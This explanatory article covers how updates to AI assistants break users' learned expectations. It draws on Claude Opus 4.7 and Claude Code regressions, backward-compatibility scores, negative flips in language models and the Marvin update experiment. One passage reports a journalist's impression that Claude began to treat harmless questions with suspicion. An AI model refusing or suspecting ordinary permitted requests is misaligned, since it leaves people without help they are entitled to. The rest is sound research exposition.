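# When an AI assistant changes and its users expect otherwise: effects on trust, success and team performance

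## What users expect of an assistant, and how the assistant can change

An AI assistant is software that answers questions, gives advice or carries out tasks for a person, usually in conversation. People who use one regularly learn what it does well, where it fails and how to phrase a request, and they arrange their work around this knowledge. But companies replace the underlying model every few months, and some assistants adjust their behaviour to the person using them. After a change, the user's knowledge may be out of date, and they can get worse results even if the assistant has improved. Researchers in human-computer interaction, machine learning and psychology have studied when this happens and how much worse the results are.

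An ordinary example is Anthropic's release of a new version of its assistant Claude in April 2026. The launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, said the model was much better at following instructions and warned that prompts written for earlier versions could therefore give unexpected results. Older models had read instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while the new one took them literally. An analyst might, for example, summarise reports every week with a saved prompt that includes the line "no more than five points". The old model would go to six or seven when a report needed it, and the analyst could come to depend on this without thinking about it. The new model would stop at five and leave out the sixth finding.

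The assistant in this case follows instructions better than before, and nothing has broken. Anthropic advised users to re-tune their prompts. In its guide for its current models, *Prompting best practices*, the company likewise tells readers to re-check any technique measured on one model before applying it to another. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the adjustment to users, who have to know that one is needed.

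### Mental models and where they come from

The analyst's view of Claude as a lenient reader is a mental model, a user's simplified picture of how an assistant works, what it can do and where it fails. Donald Norman, in a chapter of the 1983 collection *Mental Models*, observed that such models usually aren't technically accurate and don't need to be, as long as they get the person to a workable result. He also found them incomplete and unstable, since people forget details, and thought people's ability to "run" them in their heads was severely limited. So a user's expectations can drift even while the assistant stays the same.

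Users' mental models of an assistant come partly from earlier systems. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, asked 63 people what they expected of a chatbot before they used one to look up rules on business travel. Some expected to write to it as they would to a person, and others expected to type key terms as they would into a search engine. Advertisements, release notes and tips from colleagues also shape expectations. Anyone who read the Opus 4.7 announcement had reason to expect the model to follow instructions literally, though presumably many users had not read it.

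Users then correct their expectations as they use the assistant, but only about the tasks they keep trying. Someone who stopped asking an assistant to do arithmetic after a few bad answers will get no evidence that a later version can do it.

Mental models are hard to measure. Researchers mostly use questionnaires and interviews, but Vanderlyn and colleagues point out that the questions can lead people to revise their mental models. Researchers can instead infer the models from behavior, such as which of the assistant's answers people check.

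### Who changes the assistant, and who can see it

An update is a change the provider decides to make to the assistant for its users, such as a new model version. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots as a source of mental-health support, describes users as typically having no meaningful say in updates, no record of what changed and no way to decline. This fairly describes many consumer apps but is too strong as a general rule. Developers who build on Claude can request a model version by name, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, follows 246 people who had built up experience with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then chose to try GPT-4.

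How much users can see varies even within one product. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It explained the reason in a dialog inside the product, and reversed the change on April 7.
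- On March 26 it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so that the assistant seemed forgetful and repetitive. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a hidden instruction to keep answers short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

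Judging by Anthropic's account, it explained only the first of these changes to users at the time. All three changed the software around the model, not the model itself, so a user who watched only for new version names would have missed them. Because the changes reached different users on different dates, their combined effect looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Users who noticed a problem had little chance of identifying its cause.

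In all these cases the product stays available but behaves differently. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which deals with apps that offer an artificial friend or partner, distinguishes such model-level changes from the withdrawal of a companion. The distinction is also useful outside companion apps, because users may not realize that their old habits no longer apply to a changed assistant, whereas they would know this if it had disappeared.

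Implicit adaptation is a change the assistant makes for one user, without being asked, based on what it infers from that user's behaviour. The software follows rules set by its designers, and the user normally sees only the result. For example, the adaptive agent in Vanderlyn and colleagues' study classifies the user's opening message as either a specific question or a sign that the person wants guidance, then asks fewer follow-up questions in the first case and more in the second. Other systems adjust their wording to a user's mood, personality or knowledge of the subject. Two people using the same version can therefore see different behaviour, so a tip from a colleague or an answer on a help forum may be correct for one and wrong for the other.

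User-directed customisation is a change the user chooses and can see. Claude Code's /effort command, for example, lets users set the reasoning effort. This ought to be the safest kind of change because users know about it, though it helps only those who use the setting. After the March change, Anthropic added startup notices and an on-screen selector to show users they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Choosing also takes effort. Vanderlyn and colleagues favour implicit adaptation partly because requests for feedback interrupt the conversation and add to the mental load the assistant is meant to reduce.

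### Mismatch at first use and mismatch after a change

An expectation mismatch is a difference between what a user's mental model predicts and what the assistant does. It can exist from the first minute of use, without any update to the assistant. In *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 users of conversational agents about the gap between what they had expected and what they got.

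Much of the research relevant to changing assistants has measured this first-use mismatch. Bonito, Burgoon and Bengtsson (1999), in *The Role of Expectations in Human-Computer Interaction*, paired 70 people with either a human or one of five computer partners to rank items by their value for survival in a desert. Participants found the human partners more expected and rated them more highly, and human-like interface features did not close the gap. These expectations concerned an unfamiliar partner on a single task. Even Vanderlyn and colleagues, who study adaptation, gave each participant only three conversations with an agent they had never used before, so participants had no established habits for the agent's adaptation to disrupt.

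A mismatch looks different to users when it comes from a later change in the assistant. In *I used to love Claude*, a column by a technology journalist, Grush (2026) describes an assistant that had been the best available at following long, detailed threads but, over a few weeks, began to misread the writer's intent and suspect harmless questions. This is one person's impression, and it cannot separate a change in the model from a change in the questions. It does show a case that first-use studies leave out, in which an expectation fails after experience has confirmed it many times.

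The two situations probably call for different remedies. New users know they are guessing and test their guesses in their first sessions, while experienced users have good evidence for their beliefs and so have often stopped checking them. Results from new users may therefore understate the damage an unannounced change can do, but they could also overstate it if experienced users notice sooner that something is wrong.

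### What counts as doing worse

Researchers have measured several outcomes, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from treating these outcomes as one. Subjective trust is how much users say on a questionnaire that they trust the AI. Reliance, measured from behaviour, is how often they follow the AI's advice. Task success means that the user reached their goal, such as getting the correct answer. Team performance is the result the human and the AI achieve together, as distinct from the AI's own accuracy.

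The word "team" comes from research on human-agent teaming, in which people and software pursue a shared goal and divide the work. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies from that field and concluded that many of them do not address adaptability, although real teams need it.

Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, argued that people's continued use of a system needs a separate explanation from their decision to adopt it. In a survey of online banking customers, their intention to keep using the service depended on how satisfied they were and how useful they found it. Satisfaction depended partly on whether the service had matched their expectations.

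An update can make an assistant more accurate but leave the user and assistant less accurate together, as an invented example shows. A clerk processes 100 invoices with an assistant that suggests how to book each one. The old version gets the 80 domestic invoices right and the 20 foreign ones wrong. The clerk has learned this, so she accepts the domestic suggestions and books the foreign invoices by hand without error, and all 100 are booked correctly. An update then fixes the foreign suggestions but introduces errors in 10 of the domestic ones, which raises the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The clerk keeps working as before, so the number of correctly booked invoices falls from 100 to 90.

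The clerk still follows the suggestion in 80 cases, so reliance has not changed. Subjective trust may well have risen if the clerk read an announcement of the higher accuracy. A study that measured only trust would then record the update as a success. The errors do not threaten continued use until somebody finds them.

Trust and success can also diverge in real data, though less clearly. Users of Vanderlyn and colleagues' adaptive agent found the correct answer significantly more often than users of two fixed systems. They also gave higher trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

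### Two theories of unmet expectations

Much of this work draws on two older theories from outside computing. One of them, expectancy violation theory, grew out of research on personal space. In *A Communication Model of Personal Space Violations*, Burgoon (1978) found that breaking expectations about distance turned out better for "rewarding" communicators than for "punishing" ones. EBSCO's *Expectancy Violations Theory* lists the theory's core concepts as the expectation itself, how good or bad the violation is, and how rewarding the other party is.

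Expectation disconfirmation theory comes from consumer research. Richard Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) treats satisfaction as a function of the consumer's expectation and of disconfirmation, the gap between that expectation and the experience. Satisfaction in turn affects attitudes and the intention to buy. A two-stage field study of a flu inoculation supported the model.

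On either theory, a surprise can be welcome, so a mismatch need not do harm. Users might forgive an odd answer from an assistant that has served them well. In the fuller model, described in Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, bad experiences affect satisfaction more than good ones. This suggests that an update with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant surprises would leave users less happy. The model also holds that people may rely more on their initial expectations than on a technology's performance when the technology is complex and its performance is hard to judge.

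Both theories explain how people feel about a surprise, which limits their use here. The clerk with the invoices had a wrong mental model and got worse results, but was never surprised, because no expectation visibly failed. The theories therefore apply most directly to satisfaction, trust and continued use, and much less to task success or team performance.

### Where the claim of damage comes from

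Vanderlyn and colleagues make the central claim that adaptation can damage the partnership between a person and an agent when it does not match what the person expects. They support it with two studies from 2019, which differ more than the shared citation suggests.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied decision aids that a provider updates. In one experiment, people kept working with an aid after it had changed. The aids were classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They gave advice but did not converse with users, and the changes did not depend on who the user was.

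*Co-Performing Agent* (Kim and Lim, 2019) is a two-month study of an agent that learned from its user. It used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person produces some or all of the supposed AI's behaviour. The study explored how people experience cooperation with such an agent and reports the factors that affected their cooperation, but it does not report a measured loss of performance. The participants knew that they were teaching the agent, so the changes were at least partly their own doing.

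Neither study tested a conversational assistant that adapts to its user without notice, though the claim is usually applied to such assistants. It may still be true of them, but the evidence is indirect. The evidence is strongest for the updated decision aid, where one can calculate how well the human and the AI perform together before and after the change.

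## How a more accurate model can make a worse team: formal analysis and tests on trained models

Bansal and colleagues analyzed updates in a simple form of teamwork. For each case, the AI recommends an action, and a person accepts or overrides the recommendation. The person then sees whether the decision brought a reward or a loss, and so gradually learns when the advice is good.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of the work, defines the user's mental model as a function m(x), which is true for the inputs x on which the user trusts the AI and false for the rest. Real mental models only approximate the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A user whose mental model matched that boundary perfectly would accept all the good advice and override all the bad.

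Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge, so that she can offer those patients an expensive support programme. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor may keep accepting the AI's advice on these patients, and so take the wrong action for some of them.

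### Compatible updates and the compatibility score

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with the new version. Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to users. Call the old version h₁ and the new version h₂, and let A(x, h(x)) mean that version h recommends the right action on input x. An update is *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if

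> for every x: if m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)), then A(x, h₂(x)).

An update is compatible if the new version is right wherever the user trusted the AI and the old version was right. New errors on inputs where the user overrides the AI anyway do not count. The same update can therefore be compatible for one user but not another. The new hospital classifier is incompatible for a doctor who trusts it on elderly patients, but could be compatible for a colleague who trusts it only on younger ones.

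A developer with many users usually can't track what each of them trusts. A *globally compatible* update has to meet a stricter condition that leaves the mental model out:

> for every x: if A(x, h₁(x)), then A(x, h₂(x)).

Such an update makes no errors on cases the old version got right, so it is safe for any user. Few real updates will achieve this, and the compatibility score measures how close one comes:

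> C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) ÷ Σ A(x, h₁(x))

In the formula, A is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, and the sums run over all test cases. C is the share of cases the old version gets right that the new version also gets right. It equals 1 if the update introduces no new errors.

The compatibility score weights all cases equally, so it can hide the harm in the hospital example. Suppose the old classifier misclassifies 50 of the hospital's 1,000 patients and the new one misclassifies 20. Even if the old classifier was right about all 20 of those patients, the score is 930 out of 950, or about 0.98, which looks safe. But if all 20 are among 100 elderly patients, the advice is now wrong for one in five of the patients for whom the doctor had stopped questioning it.

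### What an incompatible update costs: an illustration

The size of the damage depends on the stakes. A hypothetical calculation can show this, using the payoffs from an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues found that an incompatible update lowered people's scores. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, and checking the case oneself earns nothing because the effort uses up the reward.

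At first the AI is right in 80 of every 100 cases, and the user knows exactly which cases it gets wrong. She accepts its recommendations in the 80 cases and checks the other 20 herself. An update then raises accuracy to 85%, but all 15 errors are now in cases she accepts without checking. A compatible update would reach the same 85% by fixing 5 of the original 20 errors and adding none.

| Situation | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Checked by the user | Earnings per case |
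|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | 20 | 3.2 cents |
| Incompatible update, old mental model | 65 | 15 | 20 | 0.2 cents |
| Incompatible update, boundary relearned | 85 | 0 | 15 | 3.4 cents |
| Compatible update, old mental model | 80 | 0 | 20 | 3.2 cents |
| Compatible update, boundary relearned | 85 | 0 | 15 | 3.4 cents |

After the incompatible update, the user loses 3 cents on each case she handles with her old mental model. Once she has relearned the boundary, she earns only 0.2 cents more per case than she did before the update, so it takes 15 cases to make up for each one handled with the old mental model. If she needs 30 cases to relearn the boundary, the pair needs another 450 to recover the loss. If the provider updates again before then, her total earnings could stay permanently below what they would have been without the updates, even though each version is better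 than the last.

Let n be the share of all cases that are new errors in the trusted area, d the rise in accuracy, g the reward for accepting right advice and c the cost of accepting wrong advice. On average, the team loses n(g + c) on each case decided with the old mental model and gains dg on each case after relearning. Here the loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3 cents and the gain is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 cents, a ratio of 15. If wrong advice cost only 4 cents, the ratio would fall to 6.

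The calculation assumes a user with a perfect mental model, who gains nothing at first from the 20 errors the update fixed because she was already checking those cases. A user who accepts everything would earn nothing at 80% accuracy and 1 cent per case at 85%, whichever update the provider chose. So the incompatible update immediately helps the user who accepts everything, even though it hurts the careful one. Most people are presumably between the two, and an update could help or hurt them depending on how many of the old errors they had been accepting.

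### Tests on recidivism, credit and mortality data

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary training commonly produces incompatible updates. They used three prediction tasks: whether a convicted person would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. For each task they trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, as if the developer had collected more data and released an update. They did this with both logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

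The tests measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Method | Task | Performance, old version | Performance, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
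| Logistic regression | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Recidivism | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Performance rose in all six comparisons, but the new version failed on 24% to 60% of the cases the old one had got right. The incompatible update in the illustration has a compatibility score of 0.81, higher than the score of any of these updates. The size of the improvement did not reliably predict compatibility. On the mortality data, for example, the neural network improved more than the logistic regression and kept far more of the old version's right answers.

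These figures probably overstate what a user would have experienced. A classifier trained on 200 examples gets some answers right by luck, and nobody could have learned to trust it on those cases in particular. The new version could score 0.40 and still be more accurate than the old one only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time, and few doctors would rely on such an aid. The tests do show that training on more data doesn't by itself preserve the old version's right answers.

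### Adding compatibility to the training objective

Standard training adjusts a model to minimise a loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answers. The loss takes no account of previous versions. Bansal and colleagues added a second term, which they called dissonance:

> new loss = L + λ · D, where D = L on cases the old version got right, and 0 on all others.

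The weight λ sets how much compatibility matters. In effect, each training case the old version got right counts 1 + λ times, and every other case counts once. The new model can still make errors on cases the old one got right, but the penalty for them is larger.

They compared the new-error penalty with two alternatives borrowed from model distillation, a technique in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. "Imitation" penalises the new model whenever its probabilities differ from the old model's, which pushes it to copy mistakes as well as successes. "Strict imitation" applies the same penalty only where the old model was right. Both did worse on all three tasks. Even strict imitation ties the new model to the old one's confidence levels, which came from a weaker model and were often unreliable.

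As the researchers raised λ, performance stayed nearly flat over roughly the first half of the range and then fell more clearly. Developers could therefore avoid some new errors with almost no loss of accuracy, but full compatibility would have meant giving up much of the improvement.

This penalty protects all old successes equally, although each user depends on only some of them. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises the AI aid's accuracy at spotting cancerous moles from 70% to 90% overall, but lowers it to 60% on facial moles. The researchers tried eight ways of giving extra weight to cases from a user's history, and chose for each user the one that worked best on held-out data.

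The tradeoff between compatibility and accuracy improved by around 20% on average and by about 300% for one user. But in a dataset of ten students, the chosen method did slightly worse than the ordinary penalty for three of them. The students who gained most tended to be those whose history differed most from the rest of the data. These students were only stand-ins for users, since the models predicted whether they would answer questions correctly and gave them no advice. The result therefore compares training methods and doesn't show an effect on anyone's decisions.

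*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) extends the argument beyond updates. It divides cases into those where the user accepts the AI's answer and those where the user solves the problem alone, which takes more effort. The AI's accuracy matters mainly in the first group. A developer could therefore improve the team by making the AI more accurate where people accept its advice, even if its overall accuracy fell. In the paper's experiments, models trained directly for the team's expected payoff showed improvements over ordinarily trained ones, though the payoff was calculated using an assumed rule for when people accept advice.

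### Negative flips, from image classifiers to language models

Researchers in machine learning studied the same problem under another name. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that goes from right to wrong after an update a *negative flip*, and defines the negative flip rate as the number of such cases divided by all cases. The compatibility score divides by the old version's right answers instead, so the two are related:

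> negative flip rate = old accuracy × (1 − compatibility score).

In the illustration, the negative flip rate is 0.80 × (1 − 0.8125), or 15%. Some later papers use the same name but divide only by the number of answers the old version got right, which would give 18.75% for the same update. Rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Recent work casts doubt on the idea that compatibility must reduce accuracy. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that have to learn new categories while keeping the old ones. During training only, they added a bonus to the scores of the new categories, so that the network had to separate the old categories more sharply to get them right. The new model also learned from two others, the old version and a fresh model trained on all the data. On a standard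 set of 1,000 image categories, one variant kept the overall error at about 33% and cut the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%, which still left two-thirds of the flips.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the problem to language models and cited users' mental models as a reason to care about it. When Meta's Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%. Yet 10.3% of all the questions went from right to wrong (negative flips), which corresponds to a compatibility score of about 0.86. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the new model for each task. Where the add-on predicted the correct next word, training pulled it towards the new model, and elsewhere towards the old one. This cut negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The benefits were much smaller for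 updates between models of very different ability, and in one case negative flips increased slightly.

The add-on deliberately preserves some of the old model's mistakes, whereas Bansal and colleagues had treated copying mistakes as a defect of imitation. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users may have learned to cope with a familiar error, so a different wrong answer can be worse for them than the same one. Which wrong answer the AI gives makes no difference in the accept-or-override analysis, since a user who knows the AI is wrong overrides it either way. It matters more with a chatbot, because people often repair its mistakes. For instance, someone who always deletes an unwanted closing paragraph loses this easy fix if the new version puts the unwanted text in the middle.

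All of these figures come from older models, but negative flips persist in recent commercial ones. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (August 2026), Xu and Wu tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so they asked each model every question 50 times. They changed only the model name in the request. They called a question reliably better or worse if the chance of a right answer differed between two models by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

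| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
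| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, performance reliably improved on some questions and reliably worsened on others. The same happened in a direct jump from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol. Even where the average rose, performance worsened on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' scores were neither nearly perfect nor very low, so everyday requests might show fewer changes.

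Part of the decline in following instructions came from formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored superficial layout details. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. So whether an update is compatible depends on what the user needs from the answer.

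The repeated questions also show that a change is hard to see in ordinary use. When Xu and Wu compared one answer per question from each version, only about half of the right-to-wrong changes were reliable declines, and these made up 43% of the reliable declines in the full data. The function m(x) assumes that an AI is either right or wrong on a given input. With a language model, the user has to learn the probability of a right answer, and one bad answer after an update is weak evidence that this probability has changed.

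### Can anyone predict the new errors?

If an update's new errors fell on recognisable kinds of case, a provider could warn users about them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of small open models, all of which raised average accuracy. The new errors could look arbitrary. For example, one old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved.

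The researchers had access to the internal workings of both versions, which ordinary users don't have. The new model's confidence was the best predictor of flips on multiple-choice questions. On code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the new answer often predicted flips better. The difficulty of a question for the old model only partly explained the flips. On multiple-choice questions, they clustered where the old model had low confidence, but this link was weaker in mathematics and weakest in code.

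They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of three updates they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because using the old model also lost some answers that the new model had got right. It seems unreasonable to expect users to guess where an update has introduced errors if researchers who had both models could do so only some of the time.

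Users have to guess where a model will succeed, and they generalise from what they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people, after seeing a language model succeed or fail at something, judged where else it would succeed. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not match their expectations. Where the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the cases people chose to give them. An update can therefore do harm that the compatibility score doesn't measure, because users who see the new version succeed at something hard may extend their trust to cases that neither version can handle.

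### Regression testing of prompts

Companies that build products on a language model can at least test an update on their own work before they switch. In software, a regression test checks that what used to work still does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically testing a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The tests check for new factual errors or weaker refusals and do not require identical wording. This partly solves the problem of equal weights, because the company chooses the cases that matter to it.

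The tests do find problems. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared versions of models that write Python code and found GPT-4o up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing imports, the lines that load code a program needs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of different Claude versions. One version wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. One database function passed all its tests but failed one the next day under the same model name. The paper suggests a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain the failure, given how often single answers misled Xu and Wu.

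The results also depend on how the user phrases the request. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. One standard prompt produced much higher regression rates than another across nearly all the model families, so two companies using different prompts could install the same update and get different numbers of new errors. Returning to the old version after a successful upgrade could also break more cases than the upgrade had. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the negative flips that arise when the language model stays the same and a developer replaces only the search component that supplies it with documents.

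Once tests have found the failures, someone has to rewrite the prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) recommends running the tests on the new model, revising the prompts that fail and repeating until everything passes. The company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration, and a couple of weeks once it had this procedure. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to stay on a fixed model version where the provider allows it, so that they can choose when to do this work. Most users of consumer chatbots cannot test an update first or postpone it, so they have to relearn the error boundary through mistakes.

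### Update opacity

A user may know that an update has changed the AI's answers but not understand why. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem *update opacity*. It occurs when experts who inspect a system cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ordinary opacity is the inability to explain the output of a single version.

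In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, a second patient arrives with the same relevant symptoms and history, and the system gives a different diagnosis. The newer version may be better on average, but that doesn't settle which diagnosis is right. The doctor has to weigh two conflicting outputs as well as her own judgement, and may defer to the new version out of fatigue or because it is new. Hatherley also expects update opacity to slow relearning and so prolong the period of poor team performance.

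One objection is that this holds AI to a double standard, since colleagues also change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that people can answer questions about why their advice has changed, that small updates can alter an AI's outputs drastically, and that one system may affect millions of decisions. The first reply applies less clearly to a chatbot, which will offer a reason if asked. But the current version normally has no record of how the previous one arrived at its answer, so its explanation of the difference may be plausible but unfounded.

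Hatherley considers several remedies and finds limits to all of them:

- Explanations that compare the two versions would address the problem directly, but they would only approximate the real reasons and could create false confidence.
- "Update cards" would tell users how performance, training data and known limitations have changed. They would say little about an individual case, and would be hard to maintain for a system that changes every few days.
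- Higher compatibility scores would reduce surprises at some cost in accuracy. They also require a known right answer, and in medicine there is no agreed test for some conditions, such as sepsis.

Until something better exists, Hatherley often prefers using models simple enough for people to understand for high-stakes decisions. That may be realistic for predicting readmissions, but current chatbots depend on very large neural networks, and no simple model is as capable.

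The argument would be stronger if it separated why an AI changed from where it changed. The doctor in the readmission example could protect herself if she knew that the new version makes errors on elderly patients, even if she didn't know why. Knowing the cause would help mainly in untested cases, where she has to predict new errors from general understanding. Update cards therefore seem more valuable than Hatherley allows, at least where errors follow a pattern that a card can describe. The scattered flips in language models may often lack such a pattern.

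### When users can check the answer cheaply

These results depend on checking being expensive. In the illustration, a user who checks a case earns nothing, so she gains a lot by knowing which answers to accept unchecked. If checking instead cost 1 cent of effort and always produced the right answer, a user who checked everything would earn 3 cents per case before and after any update, compatible or not. Before the update, the careful user would earn 3.8 cents per case, so a perfect mental model would be worth only 0.8 cents per case. If checking were free, a user with a wrong mental model could check everything and lose nothing.

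This protection works only if people use it. A user who doesn't know about the incompatible update and keeps accepting the same 80 cases would see her earnings fall from 3.8 to 0.8 cents per case, the same 3-cent loss as before. But a cheaper check raises how confident she should be before skipping it. With the original payoffs, accepting beats checking if the advice is more than 80% likely to be right. With the cheap check, the threshold rises to 95%, and it approaches 100% as the cost of checking approaches zero. Someone with even a modest doubt about whether the AI is still the same would then check and quickly find the new errors.

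Tasks differ widely in how easily errors can be detected. A programmer can run existing tests on new code in seconds, and a program that receives output in the wrong format often fails at once. Checking whether a summary has left out an important finding may require reading the whole report, which the user wanted to avoid.

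## Experiments with decision aids that are updated midway

The calculations so far assume that people learn where an AI fails and keep acting on that knowledge after an update. Bansal and colleagues tested this on paid online workers. They built a computer game in which an AI called Marvin gives advice, and they changed Marvin halfway through.

### The Marvin game

Players work on a virtual assembly line. An object appears, such as a blue square, and Marvin labels it "defective" or "not defective". The player can accept the label or press "compute", which always produces the right answer but earns nothing. As in the earlier calculation, a player who accepts a label earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong. The game shows the result at once, then brings up the next object.

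The software sets the true labels at random, so players can't learn to recognise a defective object. But Marvin's errors follow a rule. In one version of the game, it is wrong about objects that are both blue and square. Players see an object's shape, colour and size but not its contents, and they have to work out the rule from their gains and losses. Marvin starts out right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, neither always accepting its recommendations nor always computing earns anything on average, so players can profit only by knowing when to trust Marvin.

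Earlier experiments with the same game showed that players could learn the rule behind Marvin's errors. A better mental model of these errors led to higher scores. Players formed this model more easily when the rule involved fewer features and when Marvin's errors followed it consistently instead of partly at random.

In the update experiment, players labelled 150 objects. At the 75th, Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. They divided the players into three groups, which differed in where the new Marvin went wrong:

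- **Same boundary.** Marvin's errors followed the same two-feature rule as before.
- **Compatible boundary.** The rule gained a third feature, which only removed errors. A Marvin that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares.
- **Incompatible boundary.** The new rule also had three features, but it covered some objects that Marvin used to get right.

Players in the compatible group could keep computing every blue square and miss out only on the 4 cents they might have earned on each of the larger ones. Players in the incompatible group lost money by keeping their old habits, because they went on accepting labels for objects that Marvin had started to get wrong.

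Scores improved after the compatible update and fell after the incompatible one, although Marvin was equally accurate in both groups. The incompatible group also scored below the researchers' baseline for play without an update. The group's performance stabilized again after a period of disruption. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to players having to relearn the error boundary.

The comparison between the compatible and incompatible groups is fairly convincing. Marvin was equally accurate in both groups, and its errors followed a three-feature rule in both, so neither accuracy nor the rule's complexity can easily explain the difference. The comparison with no update is harder to assess, because none of the three groups used an unchanged Marvin and the workshop version of the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained the "no update" line.

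In the same version, Bansal and colleagues also don't give group sizes for the update experiment or report a significance test, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Some later authors describe the finding more strongly than the experiment supports. Hatherley, for example, cites it as evidence of "precipitous drops" in the performance of human-AI teams. The experiment does show a drop, but only in a single game, whose designers deliberately set the penalty for a wrong label at four times the reward for a right one.

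The random labels make the game a clean test of learning, but also unlike most work. Players could judge Marvin only by its record. A doctor who sees an AI rate a very sick patient low-risk may spot the mistake from her own training, which would soften the effect of an incompatible update. But players learned the outcome of each decision immediately. If the AI predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, the doctor may have to wait a month to find out that it was wrong, and new errors could do a lot of damage in that time.

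### The same advice for different reasons

Many decision aids explain their advice, and an update can change these explanations as well as the errors the aid makes. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested the effects of changing only the explanations.

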